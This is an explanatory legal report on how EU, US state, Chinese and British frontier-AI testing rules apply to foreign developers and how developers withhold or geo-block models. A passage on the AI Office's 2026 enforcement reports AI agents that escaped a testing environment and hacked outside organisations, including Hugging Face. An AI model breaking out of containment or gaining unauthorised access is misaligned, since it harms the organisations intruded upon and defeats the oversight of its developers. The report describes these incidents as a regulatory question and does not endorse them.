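# How Frontier AI Testing Rules Reach Foreign Developers, and When Developers Withhold Models

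## What does it mean for an AI testing rule to reach a foreign developer?

Frontier AI testing rules are laws that require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, to assess what those models can do, reduce the dangers they find, or report on both. The European Union, China and several US states have such laws. Most frontier models come from companies in the United States and China, so legislators elsewhere are mostly writing rules for foreign firms. One of these laws applies to a foreign firm when there is a territorial trigger, meaning some fact that ties the firm to the territory, such as selling a model there.

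Suppose a company trains a model in San Francisco and rents it out through an API (application programming interface), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Its customers include a software company in Paris, a bank in New York and a retailer in Shanghai. The model stays on the company's own servers on the American west coast, but the company still has to check the laws of California, New York, the EU and China, which impose duties that differ a good deal.

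### The duties

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP (elementary calculations). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, can also designate models below that threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, lists four duties for this group: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. The provider may run the evaluation itself, but signatories to a voluntary code of practice commit to using outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already judged safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

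California and New York rely on public disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, which the laws define as certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Neither law prescribes a particular test. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows, the developer writes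 its own framework and must then follow it, so the developer largely decides what testing it must do. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its law is the first to require a yearly independent audit of compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and that requirement begins in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

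A developer whose model's compute falls between 10^25 and 10^26 could have to complete a full evaluation for the EU but have no obligations to New York. By CSIS's count, the research group Epoch AI was tracking about fifteen such models in May 2026, and three above 10^26. These figures are estimates, since developers seldom publish their compute.

China's main instrument is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Much of the assessment concerns the content the service produces. The measures contain no compute threshold, so a company may have to file for a modest public chatbot but not for a far stronger model that it uses only in-house.

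Britain has no equivalent statute. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The institute employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). This arrangement does give it access to models. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation after work with developers and the US government. But a developer can decline. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it sees a model before release.

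The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, could change this. The government tabled an amendment to it on 19 October 2026. In an UnHerd opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the new clause as letting ministers inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that secondary legislation and consultation would follow, which suggests that the clause alone would not require any testing. A month later, the committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British law. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason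 was that Britain could lose access to models built overseas if it adopted such rules alone.

### The territorial triggers

| Law | Territorial trigger | What would set it off in the example |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Placing the model on the EU market | Offering the API commercially to the Paris software house |
| EU AI Act, for AI systems | Market placement or putting into service in the EU, or use there of the system's output | A firm abroad ranks job applicants with a system built on the model and sends the ranking to Paris |
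| New York RAISE Act | Development, deployment or operation of the model in the state, in whole or in part | Giving the New York bank access |
| California SB 53 | No express clause | The company trains the model in California, so the doubt concerns developers elsewhere |
| China's Interim Measures | Serving the public in mainland China | Offering a chatbot to the residents of Shanghai |
| United Kingdom | No frontier testing statute | Nothing |

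Placing a model on the market means, roughly, making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers "irrespective of" whether they are established in the Union or in a third country.

The output trigger reaches further because it applies even if the system is never offered in Europe. According to a recital, a European company could otherwise send its data to a contractor abroad, have a high-risk system process it there, and receive the results at home without the Act applying. The recital refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, whereas Article 2 requires only that the output be used there, a difference that would matter to a foreign operator who never expected a European customer. This trigger applies to AI systems, meaning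 finished applications. Article 2 does not extend it to general-purpose models, so use of a model's output in the Union does not by itself impose the evaluation duties on the model's developer.

Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer can be covered if its model is made available, "developed" or "operating" in New York. A company that ran part of its training in a Buffalo data centre would therefore seem to qualify even if it had no New York customers. The Act defines "deploy" but not "operating". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarises the law more narrowly, as covering developers who make their models available in New York. It also notes that the law excludes firms that only use, host or build on someone else's model, so the bank in the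 example has no obligations under it.

### Why lawyers dispute the word "extraterritorial"

None of the triggers in the table would penalise the San Francisco company for conduct wholly abroad, such as training a dangerous model that nobody in the territory could use. The EU Act expressly excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. New York's law applies only if the model has a link to the state, and China's only if it serves the public on the mainland. The output trigger comes closest to regulating conduct wholly abroad, because the operator there may have done no more than fulfil a contract, but it still depends on something happening inside the Union.

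The disagreement is partly about definitions. Some lawyers call a law extraterritorial whenever it binds a company based abroad, a definition that includes the EU Act. Others use the word only for laws that require no local connection, which would exclude every law in the table. Writing about EU law in 2014, the legal scholar Joanne Scott proposed a separate term, "territorial extension", for laws that apply only when there is a local connection but then judge a company partly by what it does elsewhere.

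Scott's term fits frontier rules well. An event in Paris triggers the EU's rules, but the company will do the required evaluation in San Francisco, on the same model it sells in Ohio. New York's duties extend to a large developer's internal use of its own models. The developer must describe how it manages the risks of that use and send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks, every three months unless the two agree on another schedule. Under the scope clause, these duties apply to models with a connection to New York and cover the developer's handling of them wherever it takes place.

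In the United States, the label can determine whether a state law survives in court. Under the Dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts may strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the scope clause could help New York's law survive such a challenge, and notes that California's law has no equivalent.

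The British amendment has prompted the same argument among politicians. Smith presents it as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world. Yet by Smith's account, a developer would come within the bill because, for example, an energy company or a data centre relied on its model, which could make the developer a critical supplier. That is a territorial connection, though a weak one. It is weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer might not know that a British utility was using its model.

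A company usually trains and tests one model for all its customers, so a duty in one territory can change what people get in others. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU standards beyond the EU the "Brussels effect". It happens when companies apply those standards everywhere or when other governments copy them. The extent of the effect in frontier AI is disputed, and a developer that dislikes a standard can instead keep its model out of the territory.

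### What users get

For someone in Paris, the launch of an American model can turn out in six ways:

- Full release, in which the model arrives complete and at the same time as in the United States.
- A delay, after which the same model arrives weeks or months late.
- A missing feature, such as a voice mode that works in New York and is absent in France.
- A restricted release, in which the developer gives the model only to chosen organisations, often for security work. Anthropic's Mythos began this way in April 2026.
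- A refusal to serve the territory. Developers commonly enforce this through geo-blocking, which means turning users away according to their apparent location.
- A government's order to stop. On 12 June 2026, CSIS records, the US government issued an export control directive that barred people who are not US citizens from Mythos and from Fable, another Anthropic model.

Until a model arrives, outsiders can't tell whether the developer is delaying it or refusing to release it, and sometimes the developer hasn't decided. A restricted release excludes most people in California as well as most people in Paris, so it is poor evidence that anything about Europe was the obstacle. In the June case, users in Paris lost access to Fable because of an American order, not a European testing rule.

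A model's absence from a market does not by itself show whether a law caused it, or which one. In the EU, the AI Act's testing duties apply alongside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, including in AI training, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to make parts of their products work with rivals' products. Either of these other laws could delay a launch that the AI Act would have allowed, as could a shortage of computing capacity or a decision to start with the largest market.

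Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith attributes the British delays to "regulatory friction", which may be right, but Britain has no frontier testing law that could have caused it. Some of the 7% could be due to data protection rules, or to companies treating Britain as part of a single European launch region. The difference between the UK and EU figures does not isolate the effect of the AI Act either, because the DMA also applies in the EU and not in the UK. Reynolds's warning about lost access is a forecast about testing duties in particular, so the relevant evidence would be a case in which a developer held back a model because of one.

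## When does a foreign developer's model count as placed on the EU market?

The San Francisco company's duties under the AI Act depend on its first supply of the model to the EU market. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever they are based (quoted from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The company therefore has to work out whether its model is general-purpose, whether it is the model's provider, and whether it has placed the model on the EU market.

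### The definitions

The Act loosely describes a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute its training used, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

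The 10^23 figure is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk, so the Act covers many models that never need a systemic-risk evaluation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the lighter duties for providers of these models. They must document each model for the AI Office and for firms that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

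Under Article 3(3), a company that pays another to build a model and then markets it under its own name is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to a repository run by someone else is still the provider. On the literal wording, a company that has trained a model but never marketed it isn't a provider.

Under Article 3(9), a model is placed on the EU market when it is first made available there. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A university that posts a model purely for research may fall outside this definition, but the guidelines don't specify exactly which releases count as commercial, and refer readers to the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules.

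Recital 97 lists software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as examples of ways to place a model on the market. It also treats a model as placed on the market when the developer builds it into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU, even if the developer never offers the model separately. Recitals guide how an EU law is interpreted but don't create duties of their own.

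The 2026 Digital Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change any of this. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It amended parts of Articles 2 and 3, but not Article 2(1)(a) or the definitions of provider, placing on the market and making available. It also did not change the articles that set out the duties of model providers and their representatives.

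### What the Commission counts as making a model available

The guidelines extend the recital's short list to nine routes. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU through:

- a software library or package
- an API
- a public catalogue, hub or repository from which people can download it
- a physical copy
- a cloud computing service
- a copy on a customer's own infrastructure
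- a chatbot on a website
- a mobile app in an app store
- certain internal uses, where the process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union.

None of these routes requires a public launch or an office, server or employee in Europe. Copying a model onto one customer's machines is enough, so a restricted commercial release that included a single European bank would seem to qualify.

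The Commission tightened the list after consulting on a draft. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the draft did not consistently mention the Union market, but the final version ties every example to it. The second claim is slightly too strong for the last example, where "in the Union" applies only to the people whose rights are affected. Under the other eight, launching a model only in New York does not place it on the EU market.

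The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A developer that disagrees can go to court, but may first have to risk a fine.

A developer may have to notify the Commission about a model months before launching it. Notification is due within two weeks of the model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of the provider learning that it will. The guidelines expect developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, because they have to plan and reserve it in advance. Such early notice fits awkwardly with the definition of a provider, which depends on placing a model on the market. The FAQ eases the problem by referring to models "to be placed on the EU market", which suggests that the duty depends on the developer's plans. On that reading,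 a developer would have to notify during training only if it intended to launch the model in the EU.

The guidelines also count all development by the same provider, from the start of the main training run onward, as one model. An ordinary update is therefore a later stage of a model already on the market, and the provider must keep the model's documentation and risk assessment up to date.

### Three supply chains

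Frontier developers often sell to other businesses, which build the model into their own products. The guidelines call the firm that makes the model the upstream actor and the firm that builds on it the downstream actor. In the table, the San Francisco company is upstream, and the Toronto firm is a new customer that makes recruitment software.

| Supply chain | When the model counts as placed on the EU market | Provider of the model | Provider of the product |
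|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells directly to an EU customer | When it first makes the model available in the EU | San Francisco company | San Francisco company, if it sells its own chatbot or app |
| The company supplies a Paris software house, which builds a product | When the software house first gets access | San Francisco company | Paris software house |
| The company supplies a Toronto firm, whose product later enters the EU | When the product enters the EU market or goes into service there | San Francisco company, unless it clearly excluded the EU | Toronto firm |

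A direct sale is the simplest case. A customer in Paris that buys directly from a foreign developer may have its own duties as a user of an AI system, but it does not have to evaluate the model.

When the Paris software house builds a product with the model, the San Francisco company is responsible for the model, including any systemic-risk evaluation, and the software house is responsible for the finished system. The San Francisco company's duties begin before the product launches, because supplying the model to the software house already places it on the market.

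The software house could become a model provider itself if it modified the model heavily. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. If the software house doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Few modifications currently come near the cutoff, according to the guidelines. A firm that exceeded it when modifying a systemic-risk model would have to notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties for its version.

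The Toronto case is the hardest to reconcile with the Act's wording. The San Francisco company dealt only with a Canadian customer and may not know that the recruitment software is on sale in France. Under the guidelines, it is still the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the Toronto firm becomes the provider of the model as well as the software.

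The Commission justifies this by its aim that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply with the Act. A developer could object that Article 3(10) requires a supply for the Union market, and that it supplied its model in Canada. The Commission could reply that a developer which leaves its customers free to sell in Europe has supplied the model for use there, among other places. Both readings seem arguable, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question. It rarely matters for the largest American developers, because they have already placed their models on the market by selling directly in Europe. It matters more for a developer with no European customers, which could acquire duties because someone else sold its model there.

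### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the market. The representative is a person or firm established in the Union, and the appointment must be in writing. The article gives the representative these tasks:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties
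- keep a copy of that documentation, and the provider's contact details, for ten years after the model enters the market
- give the AI Office the information it needs to verify compliance, when it makes a reasoned request
- cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities in any action concerning the model.

The authorities may contact the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. The representative can also file the provider's paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, this includes notifications of models with systemic risk and reports of serious incidents. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The authorities then get a warning they might not otherwise get, but they lose their local contact.

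The Act's fines for breaches of the model rules fall on the provider, so appointing a representative in the EU does not solve the problem of collecting them from a developer with no European assets.

Some open-source developers need no representative and are exempt from the duties to document their model for the AI Office and for firms that build on it. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters) reveals little about that data.

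To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence limited to research does not qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to pay. The developer must not charge for the model, but it can sell optional services alongside it. On the Commission's reading, a company that publishes its weights freely and sells technical support could keep the exemption, but one that offers the model only through its own paid website could not.

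The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer in Shenzhen may therefore need no representative in Europe for a small open-weight model, but does need one for a frontier model released under the same licence. Article 2 separately excludes many open-source AI systems from the Act, but this exclusion covers finished applications and does not extend to general-purpose models.

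### The dates

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider that placed a model on the market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and under the guidelines it need not retrain an old model if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or recall their models.

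The broad definition of a model affects these dates. Suppose a developer first offered a model in Paris in June 2025 and has since released several improved versions, all built on the same main training run. The Commission's approach treats these versions as one model, so the developer would seem to have until August 2027 to make them all comply. A version built on a new training run would have to comply from its first day on the market.

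Outsiders often can't tell whether a release is a new model or a later development of an existing one. AIAL, an Irish research group that studies AI accountability, had this problem when it looked for the training summaries that the Act requires. It reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might not have needed a separate summary if Sol is a later development of Luna, but if Sol is a different model, the summary was missing.

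### A developer with no office or assets in the EU

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a frontier model and uploads the weights to Hugging Face, an American company's hub for sharing models. The developer has no office, bank account or staff in Europe, but anyone in Paris can download the model.

If the release is part of the developer's business, the Act very probably applies. The Commission lists uploading a model to a public hub as a way of placing it on the market, even if the model is free. The developer remains the provider even if someone else runs the hub. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must still evaluate it and appoint a representative, despite the open licence. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may also have systemic risk, because the Act's definition includes models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones.

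Compliance among Chinese developers looks poor. By 7 August 2026, AIAL had found 39 published training summaries and thought about 20 were missing, not counting models with the 2027 deadline. Only one of the 39 came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. AIAL named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei among the companies that had recently released models, and singled out Moonshot's Kimi K3, which press reports had compared with the larger American models.

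These counts are rough because the summaries were hard to find, and AIAL may have missed some. Its complaints also extended well beyond China. Most of the summaries it graded got a C for transparency, including those of providers with large European businesses. Publishing a training summary is one of the easier duties to meet, so a missing summary suggests that a developer isn't giving the Act much attention. But it is only indirect evidence about whether the developer has evaluated its model for dangerous capabilities.

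The Commission has less power over the Hangzhou developer in practice than on paper. It can ask for information, and a refusal is itself punishable, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). It can impose a fine, but it would probably have trouble collecting it in China, because courts generally do not enforce another government's regulatory penalties. The Omnibus's new inspection powers concern AI systems, not models as such, and let officials enter business premises only in the Union. A recall order would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

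Evaluating an open-weight model is easier because the AI Office can download it and test it without the developer's help. To test a closed model, the Office would need the developer to grant access. But even with an open-weight model, it would still lack the developer's training and testing records.

A developer's incentive to comply probably depends more on its commercial plans than on its current assets. Huawei and Alibaba have European businesses that a fine or a ban could hurt. A smaller company that wants to sell an API to European firms has a reason to comply even if it owns nothing there, because its customers may not want to depend on a model that the Commission could restrict. These pressures are weakest for a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money in China.

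In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

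The Garante acted under the GDPR, six months before the AI Act's model duties began, so the case involved no testing rule. But the GDPR's territorial trigger is similar to the AI Act's. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, and the Garante did not accept that having no Italian operation put DeepSeek outside its jurisdiction. The case also suggests that regulators could act through app stores, since most people get their apps from two American companies that do have European businesses. The order did not cover the model's weights, so a firm in Milan could go on running the model on its own servers without sending any data to China.

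### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that the office now expects providers to have prepared their documentation and appointed a representative, and that it asked extra questions of providers whose models have systemic risk. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for model providers, so it saw the process firsthand but has an interest in stressing the requirement to appoint one.

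Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests for information without naming the companies involved. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that more than 30 providers from different regions received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the full list is not public.

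Some Chinese developers may well be among the recipients of the AI Office's letters. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), describes one set of requests as aimed especially at providers that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had published no training summary. That would fit most of the Chinese companies AIAL named, but no public account confirms that any of them received a letter or replied. These accounts also don't mention a fine or a market restriction, and it is still unknown how the AI Office would handle a provider that ignored it.

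The best-documented requests went to two American companies and concern the moment of market placement. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office found the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. The reports don't make clear whether these were the August requests or later ones.

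Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The argument against coverage is that the Act excludes research and testing before a model is placed on the market, an exclusion that also appears in its definition of a general-purpose model. Huxiu describes the models that escaped as still in internal testing, with no plan to release them, and calls this a structural gap in the law.

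The Commission has two possible replies. The first is that Article 2's exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could include a test in which an agent breaks into a real company. This seems a stretch, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of AI systems, not for escapes. The second relies on the guidelines, which treat a model as the same model from the start of training and require providers to assess systemic risk throughout. If a company later released the tested model in Europe, the Commission could argue that the company's duties covered the earlier testing. This argument would fail if the model was never placed on the EU market.

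The AI Office may be able to get answers without winning this dispute, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market. The office can ask how they secure and monitor those models.

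## Does keeping a model out of the EU keep it outside EU law?

A developer that does not want the AI Act's duties for models can decline to supply the EU. But the model, or text it has generated, can still reach the EU through a business elsewhere, and the developer's own European staff may be using the model.

If the developer has clearly excluded the EU and a business such as the Toronto firm brings the model in, that business becomes the provider instead of the developer. According to Orrick, the exclusion must also cover the model's integration into AI systems intended for the EU market. A contract that barred the Toronto firm from reselling the bare model but didn't mention the firm's recruitment software would therefore not be enough.

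Once a developer has supplied any version of a model in the EU, withholding later versions probably doesn't free it from the duties. The guidelines treat everything built on one main training run as a single model, so a developer that sold an early version in Paris and then withheld an improved one would seem to remain the provider of both. It could avoid the duties only by withholding a model built on a new training run.

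### What an exclusion costs the downstream firm

If the San Francisco company has excluded the EU but the Toronto firm sells its software in France anyway, the Toronto firm has two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the AI system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the two sets of rules are separate and can both apply. The model duties include summarising the training data and, if the model has systemic risk, evaluating it and keeping it secure.

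A firm that only rents access to a model could hardly do all this. It doesn't know what data the developer used, and it can't protect weights that sit on the developer's servers. Orrick notes that a firm that becomes a provider by heavily modifying a model has duties only for the modification. The Toronto firm, however, seems to become responsible for the whole model even though it trained none of it. It would probably also be in breach of contract, and the developer could cut off its access.

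In *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), the law firm Weil advises American developers that want to stay outside the EU AI Act to specifically exclude EU use in their contracts. The exclusion costs developers little beyond the lost European sales.

### Contracts, geo-blocking and licences

The guidelines require a clear exclusion but don't prescribe a form for it. Geo-blocking stops people in Europe from using the developer's own website or API, but not the Toronto firm, whose requests come from Canada even when the job applicant is in Lille. A contract can forbid that use, but the developer may not know whether the firm is complying. A developer that banned European use in its contracts but billed customers in Milan would struggle to show that its exclusion was unequivocal. Using both geo-blocking and contract terms is safer than relying on either alone.

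For an open-weight model, the licence takes the place of the contract. Meta's terms for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025), which handle images as well as text, state that the usual rights "are not being granted" to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The clause does not cover Llama 3.2's text-only models, but it covers all of Llama 4 because every model in that family is multimodal.

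Meta's clause doesn't fit the Commission's test well. It "does not apply to end users" of products that contain the models, so the Toronto firm could build its software on Llama 4 and sell it to people in France without breaking the licence. The clause also depends on where a company has its main place of business, so an American company could use the models in its Paris office. Meta has excluded many European developers but not all European use, and the Commission could reasonably treat Meta as the provider if a product like the Toronto firm's entered the EU market. Meta wrote both sets of terms before the guidelines came out in July 2025, so it can't have drafted them with this test in mind.

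Tencent's exclusion is broader. Its licence for Hunyuan-A13B, a language model from June 2025, "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea" and forbids anyone to use the model or its output there. Britain has no frontier testing law, so testing rules can't be the whole explanation for the clause. Both companies set terms separately for each release, so a firm has to check the licence for the exact version it downloads.

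It is unclear whether even Tencent's wording is enough when anyone in the EU can download the weights. In the developer's favour, the test in the guidelines is whether it clearly excluded the EU, not whether everyone obeyed. Under the Commission's general handbook on product rules, a supply also counts as making a product available in the EU only if the product is "intended for end use on the Union market" (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research). A licence that forbids European use is evidence that the developer had no such intention.

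The guidelines count against the developer because they list uploading a model to a public hub as a way of placing it on the market, and a hub that serves Paris delivers the model there whatever the licence says. The exclusion rule was also written for a different case, where a downstream business builds the model into a product and can take over the duties. If a student in Paris downloads the weights for private use, there is no such business, so on the developer's argument the model would have no provider.

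A developer could strengthen its position by requiring users to state their country and accept the licence before downloading, and by refusing those in the EU. Others could still post copies elsewhere, but these steps would show that the developer had tried to enforce its terms. If it took no such steps and knew that thousands of Europeans were downloading the model, the licence would look more like a disclaimer than an attempt to exclude EU users. The Court of Justice has not settled this question.

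Whether EU law applies may make little practical difference to a developer with no business in Europe. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that regulators can't verify what open-source providers declare about their compliance, and that offshore developers face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the rules. The licence matters more to European businesses, which would be using the model without permission and might become its provider if they sold a product built on it.

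### When only the output reaches Europe

Even if a developer fully excludes a model from the EU, the model's output can still be used there. Suppose a consultancy in Chicago drafts a market study with a writing tool built on an excluded model, then emails the study to a client in Lyon. This meets the output trigger in Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the EU when their AI system's output is used in the EU. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. The consultancy is a deployer and its client uses the study in Lyon, so the Act applies to both the consultancy and the company that made the writing tool.

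In this case the consequences are slight, because the Act imposes few duties on ordinary writing software. The toolmaker may have to ensure that software can recognise the text as machine-generated. The consultancy would have to disclose its use of AI mainly if it published such text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. If the consultancy had instead used AI to rank job applicants for the client, the system would count as high-risk. Both firms would then have much heavier duties from December 2027, including on human oversight.

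The model's developer does not have to evaluate the model in either version, because the output trigger covers only AI systems and nobody has supplied the model, or a product containing it, in the EU. A European company can therefore benefit from an excluded frontier model by hiring someone abroad who uses it, without triggering the systemic-risk duties. A developer that wants to prevent this has to forbid it by contract, as Tencent does.

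### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also withhold a model from customers everywhere and use it only inside the company, which is called internal deployment. This may be temporary; Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo worries that companies often keep their most capable models for themselves and may use them to build more capable successors. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use, but the EU Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name.

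Pistillo finds four arguments for including it, all based on the Act's rules for AI systems:

1. A provider can put a system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives an internal coding agent to engineers in Dublin appears to do that.
2. Placing a system on the market could include making it available for the company's own business. The definition requires a commercial activity but not a sale, and another EU regulation counts use in a company's own business as commercial activity.
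3. The Act covers deployers located in the Union. The Dublin engineers use the agent there, and it doesn't matter where the company developed it.
4. The Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union. If an internal system in California produces research results and staff in Dublin use them, this condition seems to be met.

The first and third arguments follow the text closely. Pistillo concedes that the second strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and nearly erases the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

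The Act's evaluation duties apply to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo argues that a model used only inside a company can meet this condition, because Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Companies usually build a model into a system, such as a coding agent, before staff use it, because they can do little with the bare model. Pistillo adds that if the Act left these models out, it would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

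This reply relies heavily on Recital 97. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Pistillo rejects a broad research exemption suggested by Recital 109 because a recital can't override the Act's articles. An opponent could use the same principle against his reading of Recital 97, since Article 3 defines placing on the market as a supply for the Union market. Pistillo's defence is that a recital may still help interpret an unclear article.

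Recital 97 also has a sentence that favours developers. The model duties should "in any case not apply" to a provider's own model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo cites the guidelines' mention of "internal processes" to support the wide reading. But according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines attach similar conditions.

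### The research exceptions

Two further objections come from the Act's exceptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only to do AI research.

Pistillo thinks few frontier models would qualify. A model trained for general use doesn't have science as its sole purpose, and Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. The Act defines neither, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it has a separate category for research on developing products. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train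 to deceive so that they can study deception, but not an internal model that helps improve the training of the next commercial model.

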